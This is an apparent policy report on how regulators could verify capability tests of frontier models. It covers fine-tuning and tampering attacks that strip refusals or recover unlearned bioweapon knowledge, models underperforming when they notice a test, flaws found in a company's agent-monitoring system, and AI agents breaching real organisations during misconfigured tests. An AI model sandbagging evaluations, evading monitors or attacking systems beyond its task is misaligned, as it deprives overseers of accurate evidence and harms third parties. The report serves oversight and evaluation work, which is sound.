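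O'Neil asks whether a system already in use is harming people. Casper and colleagues also ask whether a system could do harm in response to an input nobody has tried, or after someone has modified it. Casper and colleagues have the better argument when a regulator is deciding whether to approve Tarn-2, because the regulator has no record of past use to examine and is worried about the worst things the model could do, which may be very rare.

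O'Neil is right, though, that an auditor can show that a problem exists without explaining it. If outside testers get Tarn-2 to break into 30% of realistic networks, the regulator can require safeguards without knowing how the model works internally. Black-box testing can be enough to justify restricting a model, but it is much weaker grounds for approving one. Her approach also suits monitoring after release, except for harms so severe that waiting for the first case would be unacceptable.

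### Testing models by altering them

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how much ordinary prompting misses. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, and used eight "unlearning" methods to remove knowledge of biology that could help someone make a weapon. They saved eight versions from each method and added one that other researchers had published, for a total of 65 models.

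They then tried to recover the knowledge with 11 attacks. Five changed only the input, and the other six changed the model itself by disturbing its internal calculations, removing some of its weights or training it further. A multiple-choice biology test measured how much knowledge came back.

The original model scored 70%. The most successful unlearning method reduced the score to 26%, about the same as guessing, with little damage to the model's other abilities. The best of the five input attacks raised it only to 28%, even though some of these attacks used the model's internals to find effective prompts. The best attack that altered the model raised it to 66%. A regulator with only black-box access would probably have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

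The fine-tuning attacks used at most 128 examples and 16 rounds of adjustment to the weights. That little training could hardly have taught the model the subject from scratch, so most of the knowledge was probably still there. One unlearning method resisted almost all the fine-tuning, but it left the model barely able to write fluently.

Che and colleagues also asked whether fine-tuning could help testers estimate the effect of prompts they hadn't thought of. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two types of fine-tuning recovered at least as much knowledge as the best input attack. AISI then supplied a private attack that most of the researchers couldn't see, and fine-tuning did at least as well on 60 of the 65. Fine-tuning therefore usually gives a cautious estimate of what clever prompting could achieve, but the estimate can be too low.

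This is strong evidence that prompting can miss a suppressed ability, but weaker evidence about how often it does. All 65 models came from one small model, and many were successive versions from the same training run, so they aren't 65 independent cases. The experiment also tested knowledge that the model had once displayed, so it doesn't show that a little training can give a model an ability it never had.

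### OpenAI's worst-case study

In August 2025 OpenAI used fine-tuning to help decide whether to publish the weights of gpt-oss-120b. The model's refusals would offer little protection after release, because anyone could download it and train it to stop refusing. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's staff tried to make the model as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking.

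The researchers imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, who could train an existing model further but not build one of the same quality. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero with little effect on its general ability. They then trained one version on biology, with access to a web browser, and another on 264 hacking challenges.

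The biology training had a large effect on some tests. On a set of questions about making biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained model beat the human expert baseline. The retrained model still fell short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. Overall, it did no better than OpenAI's o3, which the company had already judged to be below its "High" capability threshold. SecureBio's four tests gave a similar result.

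After the hacking training, the model improved on professional-level challenges by less than the margin of error, and without hints it failed in all five simulated networks. The original model had never refused the hacking tasks, so the training had no refusals to remove. Most of the model's failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching published software for flaws, but would struggle to do so unnoticed on a live network.

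OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal safety group reviewed the work and concluded that the model had not reached High in either field. OpenAI then released the weights.

This study provides much better evidence than a test of the released model would. The developer's own staff used their most effective training methods, which few outsiders could match. They also retrained gpt-oss but not the open models they compared it with, which if anything made gpt-oss look more dangerous. But Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed some of the model's abilities, because their training data was limited, their tools were simple and they did not restore the hazardous biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

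A regulator would have other doubts about the study. OpenAI chose the attacker's budget, did the training and interpreted the results of a test that could have stopped its own release. The comparison with o3 is reassuring only if OpenAI's earlier judgement of o3 was right. The staff also tested a near-final version of gpt-oss, which they said was about as capable as the released one. The methods failed to make a 2025 model better at hacking, but that is very weak evidence of what they would do to a model from late 2026.

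*TamperBench* (2026) makes such tests easier to repeat by providing a common set of attacks, defences and measurements. It checks both whether a modified model has stopped refusing and whether it is still useful. In September 2026, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* recommended that developers test biological models after hostile fine-tuning and before release.

Another approach is to count refusals separately. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which compares a new open model with 12 others, does this for several biology tests by having another AI model decide whether each response is a refusal. This shows how much of a low score comes from refusals, but not what the model would have answered if it hadn't refused.

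### Fine-tuning without a copy of the weights

A regulator could ask the developer to run a study like OpenAI's to an official specification. For Tarn-2, the specification might state:

- which version of the model Tarn must start from;
- the imagined attacker's skills, data and computing budget;
- the kinds of training and tools that Tarn must try;
- the point at which Tarn may stop, such as when further training no longer improves the score;
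- a requirement to report every run.

The regulator should also set the final test and keep the questions secret until training ends. Otherwise Tarn could choose training data that avoided the relevant skills.

Tarn would still have a reason not to try very hard. The regulator could at least check the competence of Tarn's team by giving it a model with a hidden ability that the regulator already knows about. Che and colleagues have published 64 of their models, so the regulator could prepare something similar and see how much of the ability the team recovers. If the team failed, it could not credibly claim to have found the limit of Tarn-2. Success would show that the team had the skill, but not that it had used the same skill on Tarn's own product.

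The regulator could avoid this problem by using a fine-tuning interface to choose the training for itself. Its testers would upload examples, the developer's servers would train a separate copy of the model on them, and the testers would question that copy without receiving the weights. Casper and colleagues thought auditors would need more flexible interfaces than the one OpenAI then offered customers for fine-tuning GPT-3.5.

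A service that lets customers train a model may be a poor substitute for the training OpenAI's staff did. It may block harmful training examples, or allow training only on written answers and not on long tasks with tools. Casper and colleagues note that developers may spend weeks or months finding training settings that work, so testers starting from nothing could easily train the model badly and wrongly conclude that it lacks a capability. Testers would need the developer's code and advice, and the same contractual protection for their training examples as for their test questions. Some work would still have to happen on the developer's premises because it can't be done through an interface.

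### Safety margins and retesting

Even good testers will probably miss some of what a model can do, so a regulator can act before a measured score reaches the threshold. Che and colleagues compare this caution to designing buildings to bear several times the expected load. The safety margins in the EU's Code of Practice follow the same principle.

A regulator can set a simple margin by dividing the threshold by the factor by which better elicitation might raise the result. Suppose safeguards are mandatory for a model that can complete 14-hour hacking tasks, but the testers can use only 2.5 million tokens per task. In AISI's results, raising the budget to 50 million tokens increased the estimate about sevenfold. The regulator could therefore require safeguards once the 2.5-million-token test gives a result of two hours.

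The choice of factor can determine whether Tarn-2 needs extra safeguards. Its measured break-in rate is 6% and the threshold is 20%. With a factor of three, the regulator would require the safeguards at a measured rate of 6.7%, so Tarn-2 would not need them, but with a factor of four it would require them at 5%, and Tarn-2 would. The factor doesn't cover sampling error. If the regulator applied it to the upper bound of about 15% instead of the measured 6%, a factor of 1.4 would put Tarn-2 over the threshold.

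Nobody has measured a new model's elicitation gap as reliably as engineers measure the strength of steel. The best available approach is to test a few important tasks very thoroughly, compare the results with those from less thorough tests, and use the difference as a safety margin for the remaining tasks. A margin taken from older models may be too small, since newer ones tend to gain more from extra computing power, but a very large margin would restrict many models that pose little danger. Margins also can't replace fine-tuning, because no reasonable margin would have caught the unlearned model that scored 28% under the best prompts and 66% after tampering.

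The gap between what tests show and what a model can do can also grow after approval. Even if the model's weights stay the same, other people may write better tools for it, publish useful documents or discover more effective prompts. Falling prices have a similar effect, because a criminal may be able to afford one year what only a government could afford the year before. AISI is trying to predict the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones, which would make frequent retesting more practical.

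A regulator could make each approval expire after a fixed period, and require an earlier retest if a new method raised scores on similar models by more than the margin the regulator had allowed for. Tarn would have to keep the approved version and its testing software available, so that any change in the score came from the new method and not from a change in the model.

If Tarn sells access through its own servers, it can still strengthen its filters or withdraw the model after a worrying retest. Once it has published the weights, the regulator can only warn people. A regulator should therefore demand a larger safety margin and more thorough fine-tuning tests before it approves an open release.

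## Deeper inspection on the developer's own machines

An inspector can have white-box access to a model without receiving a copy of its weights. On the developer's own computers, the inspector can record the model's internal calculations, alter them, or retrain the model. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both let outsiders work inside their offices, though mainly to examine the companies' records and security systems.

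An inspector might use white-box access to check whether Tarn-2 does worse when it notices a test, which black-box tests may not reveal. The inspector would give the model some obviously artificial tasks and some realistic ones, record its internal activity, and look for a pattern that appears only in the artificial ones. The inspector would then subtract that pattern from the model's activity while it attacked the 50 simulated networks. If the break-in rate rose from 6% to 25%, the original score was too low. If it stayed at 6%, the regulator would be only slightly reassured, because the inspector might have found the wrong pattern. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) lists this technique, called steering, among those outsiders could use with deeper access.

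### A supervised room

The simplest arrangement is a room at the developer's offices with computers that connect to the model and to little else. Inspectors bring in their questions, analysis code and training examples, and leave their phones and laptops outside. They may take out scores and a written summary once the developer has checked them for trade secrets. The developer controls the logs because it owns the machines, so inspectors should take a copy with them each evening so that they can tell if someone edits the logs later.

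The exit check lets the developer remove unwelcome findings along with its secrets. A regulator can reduce this risk by agreeing with the developer beforehand on which information may always leave, such as every success rate and the settings that produced it.

Tlaie and Farrell prefer on-site inspection to remote access because it gives the developer the most control over the weights. In March 2025, however, they called it "currently unfeasible" because AI has no equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency and governments may see foreign inspectors as intruders or spies. These political obstacles would be serious for a European official who wanted to inspect a model in California, but much less so for an American regulator or for evaluators whom the company invites. Tlaie and Farrell suggested voluntary visits until governments could agree on binding rules.

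OpenAI hosted such a visit from 21 July to 11 August 2026. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher. The researchers had escorts and used OpenAI devices that never left the premises. They could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. They found several weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's own AI agents. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified the fixes.

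The pilot is good evidence that outsiders on a short, closely supervised visit can find problems a company has missed. But the researchers examined a monitoring system, not a model's capabilities, so the pilot doesn't show that three weeks would be enough for a white-box capability test.

### A remote interface

Inspectors can also analyze the model without visiting the developer. They write a program that might record the model's activity on 1,000 prompts and test whether that activity predicts failure. The developer checks the program for attempts to copy the weights, runs it alongside the model and sends back the results. Tlaie and Farrell call this "de facto white-box" access, because the inspector can run any process on the model indirectly but can't copy its weights.

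Limiting how much data can leave the developer's servers makes a model much harder to steal. If the interface released at most one gigabyte a day, a thief would need about five and a half years to extract a two-terabyte model. The limit would also restrict inspectors. Suppose a model has 100 layers, or successive stages of calculation, and each produces 10,000 two-byte numbers for every token. A full record of these numbers for a single 1,000-token answer would take up two gigabytes, which an inspector would need two days to export. The analysis therefore has to run on the developer's servers, and only its results can leave.

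The developer must approve each program, which weakens this method. It learns what the inspector suspects by reading the program, and it can reject an analysis that might embarrass it. The two sides could agree in advance on permitted operations, such as recording, steering and fine-tuning, so that the developer could refuse a program only on security grounds.

Both sides can keep logs. The inspector's copy proves what the inspector asked for and received, but not what the server did in between. Tlaie and Farrell suggest checking the model file's digital fingerprint before the test, so that nobody can substitute a weaker model. But if the developer's server calculates the fingerprint, the inspector still has to trust the server. Secure hardware may eventually reduce this problem.

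Some protections would also make the results less useful. Tlaie and Farrell recommend adding random noise to results to hide details of the model and its training data. If the noise typically moved a score by three points, a regulator with a 20% threshold couldn't be confident that a reported 18% was truly below it. Tlaie and Farrell cite projects such as NNsight and the National Deep Inference Fabric, which build tools for examining large models, as evidence that remote inspection is technically possible, but they don't describe a trial on a closed frontier model.

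### Tests that staff run while the regulator watches

In a witnessed test, the regulator brings the tasks and a list of settings, the developer's staff enter the commands, and the regulator watches and takes home the outputs. A developer should find this easier to accept than the other arrangements because no outsider touches the model. It also makes some kinds of dishonesty much harder. If the regulator picked Tarn's test networks from a sealed list on the morning of the test, Tarn couldn't prepare for them or leave out a bad run.

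Watching the developer's staff run tests is a poor way to judge whether they have drawn out the model's full capabilities. An official with no engineering background may not notice that the staff have written a weak prompt or left out a useful tool. The display could also mislead the official, because software can behave differently during an inspection, as Volkswagen's did in emissions tests. The regulator should therefore bring an expert who can interrupt, change a setting and ask for unplanned runs.

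A regulator can't witness every test, so it will also need to check records of earlier ones. Suppose Tarn reports 200 runs and has falsified 20 of them. If the regulator picks 15 at random and compares them with the machines' original logs, the chance that it picks at least one of the falsified runs is

1 − (180/200 × 179/199 × … × 166/186) ≈ 81%.

This works only if the logs are genuine and complete. To make them harder to alter, Tarn can include a fingerprint of the previous entry in each new one. Deleting or changing an entry would then break the sequence, unless Tarn recalculated every later fingerprint. If Tarn also sends the latest fingerprint to the regulator every day, it can't rewrite older entries without the regulator finding a mismatch. Tlaie and Farrell recommend permanent logs of this general kind. But Tarn could still run a test on a machine that isn't connected to the logging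 system.

### Which kinds of access are riskiest

Each of these arrangements exposes something that a thief might want. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, tried to work out how much risk each kind of access creates. Their study for RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, contains an "Access–Risk Matrix" that compares types of access with seven security risks:

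- theft of the model;
- reconstruction of the methods used to build it;
- manipulation of the model;
- bypassing of its safeguards;
- accidental exposure of sensitive information;
- stolen login details;
- access that continues after it should have ended.

The summary counts six types of access, from asking the model questions to examining the computers that run it. The full matrix divides these into eight rows and adds a column for using the model as a weapon. A "high" rating means the attack would be significantly harder without that type of access, and "medium" means the access helps but isn't the main route.

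| Type of access | Risk | Rating | Some of the matching controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking questions and seeing answers | Theft, by training an imitation on the answers | Medium | Watermarked outputs; limits on access; review of session logs |
| Reading the model's internals | Theft, by copying the weights | High | Secure hardware; systems that block exports; security screening of staff |
| Changing the model's internals | Bypassing of safeguards | High | Fine-tuning in an isolated environment; a time limit on access |

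Hurel and colleagues consider the ability to change a model's internals the most dangerous type of access overall. For a capability test, though, inspectors can alter a separate copy that the developer later deletes, so their changes should never reach customers. The study supports keeping the weights on the developer's machines. One of its examples is LLaMA, which Meta distributed to approved researchers in 2023 and whose full weights soon appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network.

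The ratings are expert judgements based on three workshops, published research and known incidents, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative. Google, which supported the project, has an interest as a developer in how much access outsiders get, although the study argues for making more outside testing possible. The study didn't cover government regulators. Many of its controls depend on a contract between a developer and an evaluator, under which the developer might vet the evaluator's staff. A regulator could adopt most of the technical controls, but it shouldn't let developers decide which officials may inspect them.

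### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. He proposed bringing outside evaluators into AI companies, and OpenAI promised to do something similar, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

Anthropic announced its arrangement on 15 October. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are off limits. UA.News reports that Anthropic is also encouraging staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks.

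Embedded evaluators can look for things that nobody has chosen to show them. At Tarn, they might learn about the abandoned first run from an internal chat or an engineer. They can also see whether a model changes between testing and release. However, the company runs their accounts and the logs, so it can probably see which documents they open, and it could keep a sensitive project on a system they can't reach.

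METR would find it hard to interpret a model's internal calculations without details of the architecture, so the arrangement gives METR deep access to the company but not necessarily to the model. It should help most with identity and truthful reporting, and less with elicitation, although METR may learn a lot about how thoroughly Anthropic tests its models.

The powers Anthropic announced are limited to looking, asking questions and publishing. A regulator would need separate legal authority to delay a release based on METR's findings. OpenAI's summer pilot came before its promise, and the company said the findings would help shape later work with METR and others.

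### The right to publish

METR's work in 2026 shows how much the terms for publishing findings can differ. Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* reproduces METR's description of a study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In September, METR (2026) published a summary of its tests of Claude Opus 5.5. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, examines how far AI is speeding up the company's own research.

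| METR's work | Access | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Study of four companies, early 2026 | Internal models and their written reasoning; non-public evidence about risks | Companies approved which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but had no editorial control |
| OpenAI pilot, July–August | Internal code, documents and some staff | Evaluators published only a broad summary; OpenAI could redact it, and they couldn't independently disclose the redactions |
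| Tests of Claude Opus 5.5, September | Remote connection for ten business days | Anthropic could review and edit the summary; METR approved the final text |
| Study of research speed at Anthropic, August–October | Internal data, results from unreleased models and staff interviews | Anthropic could redact any non-public information; METR could disclose that it had done so |
| Embedded team at Anthropic, announced in October | Similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessment staff | Anthropic can't veto findings and can redact only narrow categories; METR can publicly question the redactions |

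The embedded team has the strongest publication rights of the five, but these may have required negotiation. NDTV, citing a Reuters report, says that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, and that Anthropic later became more open in negotiations.

The November study is separate from the embedded programme, as Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish explained in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). It is still a useful guide to what deep access can achieve. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks at nearly twice its earlier rate, although the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. A recent Anthropic system card had put it at 1.7. METR's estimate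 was higher because it included data from unreleased Anthropic models, which an outsider with ordinary access would not have seen.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That is a reasonable argument for keeping the evidence from competitors, and therefore from the public, but a much weaker one for keeping it from a regulator with a duty of confidentiality. A regulator that relies on embedded evaluators should have a legal right to their unredacted report.

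METR has used its right to disagree. In May, METR (2026) wrote that the part of Anthropic's February risk report it had reviewed did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the company had read too much into a small staff survey. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A regulator that had read only Anthropic's report might not have known that there was doubt about whether the models had crossed the threshold.

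### Keeping inspectors independent

These disagreements are encouraging, but they don't prove that METR is fully independent. The companies still choose their evaluators. According to METR's *Featured Research*, it doesn't accept payment for this work, but companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and tokens. Its staff, like AISI's, may feel pressure not to upset the companies that give it access.

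Anthropic's system of three access tiers may add to the pressure. SecureBio is in the lowest tier, where evaluators need approval to publish. It is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and better publication rights afterwards. SecureBio therefore has something to gain from pleasing Anthropic, though it may well be completely candid.

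Researchers who share an office with the company's staff for months may also befriend them or come to accept the company's way of thinking. Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which officials work permanently inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, thinks the comparison counts against Anthropic, because banks get whole teams of examiners and rotating staff. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects the six to spend most of their time just keeping up with internal documents.

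Krell is right that six people can't check everything, but they don't need to if they can choose what to inspect and the company can't predict their choice. The bigger difference between these evaluators and bank examiners is that bank examiners work for the government. A regulator could come closer to that arrangement by appointing the evaluators itself, moving them to another company every year or two, and paying them from a levy on all developers. It should also protect private interviews with staff, which METR has asked developers to allow.

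### Accidents during testing

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026 that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* notes that AI agents attacked real companies during tests before release. Keeping the weights on the developer's machines did not prevent this harm, because a model can still act on other people's computers if the test environment connects it to them.

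Using deep access well increases the danger, because a model that doesn't refuse requests and that inspectors have trained to be better at hacking may do more damage than the product would if it gets out of a simulation. Inspectors should therefore restrict internet access and monitor each run live, as AISI has done since its own accident in July. Someone who didn't design the test should also check the settings before each run. Logs should be kept where the model can't alter them. When the inspection ends, the developer should delete the modified model and close the inspectors' accounts.

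The regulator and the developer also need to decide before a test who can stop it, who must warn any victims and who pays for any damage. If an inspector designed the test and the developer's staff set up the network, each could easily assume that the other had checked the connection.

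## Test results attested by secure hardware

An inspector who works on a developer's machines has to trust what those machines report, including which model file they ran. Some processors can now sign a record of what they loaded, using a key that the machine's owner can't read. A regulator can check this record from anywhere, without seeing the weights. The regulator then has to trust the chip's maker instead of the developer's account of what ran.

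### An isolated area inside a processor

Encryption protects files in storage and when they are sent over a network. But an ordinary computer has to decrypt data before working on it, and whoever controls the machine can then read or change the data. This is a problem when two organisations that don't trust each other need to share a computer. If the computer belongs to Tarn, Tarn can read the regulator's test questions, and if it belongs to the regulator, the regulator can copy Tarn's weights.

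A *trusted execution environment* (TEE), or enclave, is an isolated area of a processor that the machine's operator should not be able to read or change. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how current versions work. When an enclave starts, the chip creates a key, which it uses to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory and destroys when the enclave stops. The key stays in dedicated hardware that no software can read. Someone who opened the machine and read the memory directly would find only encrypted data.

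The hardware protects an enclave's contents from the operator, but not from bad software inside the enclave. A program that accepted remote logins would let an administrator in, and one that could send messages might send out the weights. Enclaves therefore run modified software with remote login, keyboard and screen access, and similar features switched off.

Early enclaves had little memory and protected a single program, but newer ones can hold a whole virtual computer. Large models also need graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI calculations. Nvidia's H100 was the first GPU to offer an enclave, according to Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025).

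### How a chip vouches for what it ran

A remote regulator can't see whether Tarn is running a real enclave. Hardware attestation is meant to stop Tarn from running an ordinary program that imitates one, reading all the questions and sending back any score it likes.

The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives a pair of keys from these numbers. It signs records with the private key, and anyone can check the signatures with the public key. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for the public key, so the regulator can tell that a signature came from a genuine chip.

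As the enclave starts, each layer of software calculates a fingerprint, called a measurement, of the next layer before running it. The chip signs these measurements. If Tarn changed one line of the software, the measurement would be different.

A measurement is useful only if the regulator knows which software it belongs to. Trask and colleagues therefore want developers to build enclave software from public source code, with a process anyone can repeat exactly. The regulator, or an expert it trusts, can then build the same software and compare the measurements. This doesn't work for the lowest layers of software, because the chip maker keeps that code secret.

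A record of a test has to cover more than the software. For Tarn-2, it might contain:

- the measurements of the enclave's software;
- the fingerprint of the model file;
- the fingerprint of the test program and its 50 networks;
- the result, for example "14 break-ins";
- a random number that the regulator has just sent, so that Tarn can't pass off an old record as a new one;
- the chip's signature over all of this.

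The regulator checks the signature, compares the fingerprints with the ones it expects, and makes sure that the random number is its own.

### From loading the model to publishing the result

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, turned these parts into a complete procedure for safety tests. It works as follows:

1. The auditor and the regulator agree on the test program and the questions.
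2. An enclave starts from public software, creates a new pair of encryption keys, and publishes a signed record of its software and its public key.
3. The developer checks this record, encrypts the weights so that only this enclave can open them, and uploads them. The auditor does the same with the test program and the questions.
4. The enclave decrypts both uploads and calculates their fingerprints. It then runs the test in a sandbox, a further closed-off area, so that neither the model's code nor the test program can interfere with the measurements.
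5. The test program produces one overall result. The enclave signs a record that links the result to the model and the test, publishes it in a public log, and shuts down.

For step 5, the paper's text describes a signed record that includes the result, but its printed algorithm signs only the fingerprints of the model and the test, then publishes the result separately. The omission is probably a mistake. A real system would have to sign the result too, or someone could change 14 break-ins to three after the test.

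The procedure can also cover the model after its release. The developer loads the model into a second enclave, which looks up the published record and runs the model only if its fingerprint matches. Each answer to a customer then comes with a signed record that links it to the tested model and its score. This would be better evidence than a promise that Tarn was running the tested model, because a version that Tarn had kept training until May would have a different fingerprint from the one tested in March. But Tarn would have to run its whole service inside enclaves and have the model retested after every change to the weights.

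### What the prototype cost

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on AWS Nitro Enclaves, an Amazon cloud service, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with eight billion weights. The enclave had no GPU and limited memory, so they ran the model on an ordinary processor and compressed each weight to four bits. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks. The first consists of multiple-choice questions on many subjects (MMLU), the second of news articles to summarize, and the third of messages that may provoke toxic replies.

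| | Enclave | Same number of processor cores, no enclave | GPU, no enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bits per weight | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers on MMLU | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity of summaries to the reference (higher is better) | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The enclave itself did little harm to accuracy. With 500 questions, the gap between 51.4% and 52.6% could easily be due to chance. Schnabl and colleagues attribute the drop from the GPU scores to the compression and to a smaller limit on how much text the model could handle at once.

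At these prices, a token from the enclave cost about 48 times as much as one from the GPU. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times matches the cost of the ordinary processor without an enclave relative to the GPU. The enclave only roughly doubled the cost, and the rest of the increase came from using an ordinary processor instead of a GPU.

The prototype ran a model much smaller than a frontier model. Its compressed weights would take up about four gigabytes, and the trillion-weight model described at the start would take up 500 times as much. At 1.84 tokens per second, the prototype would need more than six days to generate a million tokens. A single attempt at the smallest budget in AISI's study of hacking tasks, 2.5 million tokens per task, would take up to 16 days.

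Compression also makes it harder to establish that the tested model matches the one customers will use. The enclave can sign a record that it made the small version from the full one, but this doesn't show that the two are equally capable. If compression removed some of Tarn-2's hacking ability, tests of the small version would understate the full model's danger, even if the record were genuine. A regulator should insist on testing the version that customers will use.

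Secure GPUs should remove much of the computing overhead. Schnabl and colleagues expected a version using them to have an overhead of perhaps five times. Trask and colleagues put the extra computing for the H100's secure mode at less than 5%, but that figure comes from Nvidia, which sells the chip.

### Keeping both the weights and the questions secret

The procedure lets the developer hide its weights from the regulator and the regulator hide its questions from the developer. Only the agreed result leaves the enclave. Trask and colleagues explain this with an old puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without telling each other how much they have. Both could inspect a simple program that compares two numbers, check that an enclave is running it, and then each enter their wealth. The program would output who is richer, delete the numbers and shut down.

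Hiding the test questions matters because contracts may not keep them out of later training data, where they can end up by accident. Trask and colleagues cite research that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in about half of the 31 models it examined.

The regulator and the developer have to agree on what the result will include. The developer will want it to be small, because a malicious test program could hide pieces of the weights in a large output. The number of networks that Tarn-2 broke into, from 0 to 50, carries less than six bits of information, and a two-terabyte model contains 16 trillion bits, so a thief could learn almost nothing about the weights from the score.

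A regulator can also learn very little from a single number. Testers learn that a model has refused, cheated or lacked a tool by reading the records of its attempts, as METR did with GPT-5.6 Sol. If they get only the score, they can't tell a lack of ability from a badly designed test. A better rule would let the regulator take the full records out of the secure hardware, up to a fixed size, without the developer seeing them. An outside tester with an ordinary connection can already read the model's answers, so this would reveal little new.

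Millionaires can agree on the whole program because it contains no secrets. But a model's software may reveal how the developer built it, and a test program may reveal what the regulator is looking for. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side black out part of its code, provided the hidden part uses only functions from an approved list. The list might allow the addition and multiplication of large tables of numbers but nothing that could send data out of the enclave. The regulator then knows the hidden code can't leak its test questions, even without knowing exactly what the code does.

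This protects secrets better than it ensures an accurate test result. Tarn could write hidden code that used only approved arithmetic and still made the model worse at hacking. The regulator could guard against this by requiring the released product to run the same code, with the same fingerprint, so that weakening the model in the test would also weaken the product.

### The pilots

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for sharing private data, tried the method in 2024 with Anthropic and AISI (then called the AI Safety Institute). *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes a small experiment on an H100 GPU in Microsoft's cloud. GPT-2, a public model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's secret weights, and five questions from a public biology dataset stood in for AISI's secret test.

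The whole process took 28 minutes, with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took 71 seconds, and most of the rest was spent writing the test code together and approving it. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* concluded from the exercise that a government body and an AI company can negotiate and enforce shared control over a test. That is fair, but neither side had anything to lose. A company's security team might take far longer than half an hour to approve a test of its best model.

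Google DeepMind went further in 2026. On 27 August, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, announced tests of a commercial model whose weights really were secret, using prompts that really were private. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and it ran in an H100 enclave on Google's own cloud with OpenMined's PySyft software. There were two tests:

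- The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), where Miles Brundage, the lead author of the four audit levels, works, used unreleased prompts from MLCommons, an organisation that runs AI benchmarks.
- Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts, which tried to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the model's responses.

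This is the best evidence so far that mutual secrecy can work between organisations with real secrets. Google's security and legal staff had to approve the arrangement, which may have been harder than building it. However, all the detailed accounts come from the participants. Flash-Lite is also one of Google's smaller models, and Google calls it "frontier class" rather than its most capable model. The tests were prompts about harmful content, so they probably revealed more about what the model would say than about what it could do.

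A hacking test would be much harder to fit into an enclave. The model would need a simulated network to attack, and some of AISI's runs last for many hours. The whole network would have to run inside the enclave, or the machines simulating it would have to produce their own signed records. Otherwise, Tarn could secretly make the network harder to break into and still show a genuine record for the model.

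Other fields may help the method mature. IT Brief New Zealand reports that Google Cloud and MLCommons have launched a service that uses enclaves to test medical AI on patient data without exposing the data or the model. NIST, the American standards agency, is working with OpenMined on secure evaluations that should inform voluntary standards. A regulator could use such standards to specify what a signed record must contain.

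### What is available and what needs research

Companies can already buy enclaves for ordinary AI work. Google Cloud offers them on Blackwell, the generation of Nvidia GPUs after the H100, and Apple uses the service to process private data. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* outlines a second approach for AI chips without their own enclave, which is to connect the chip to an enclave in an ordinary processor.

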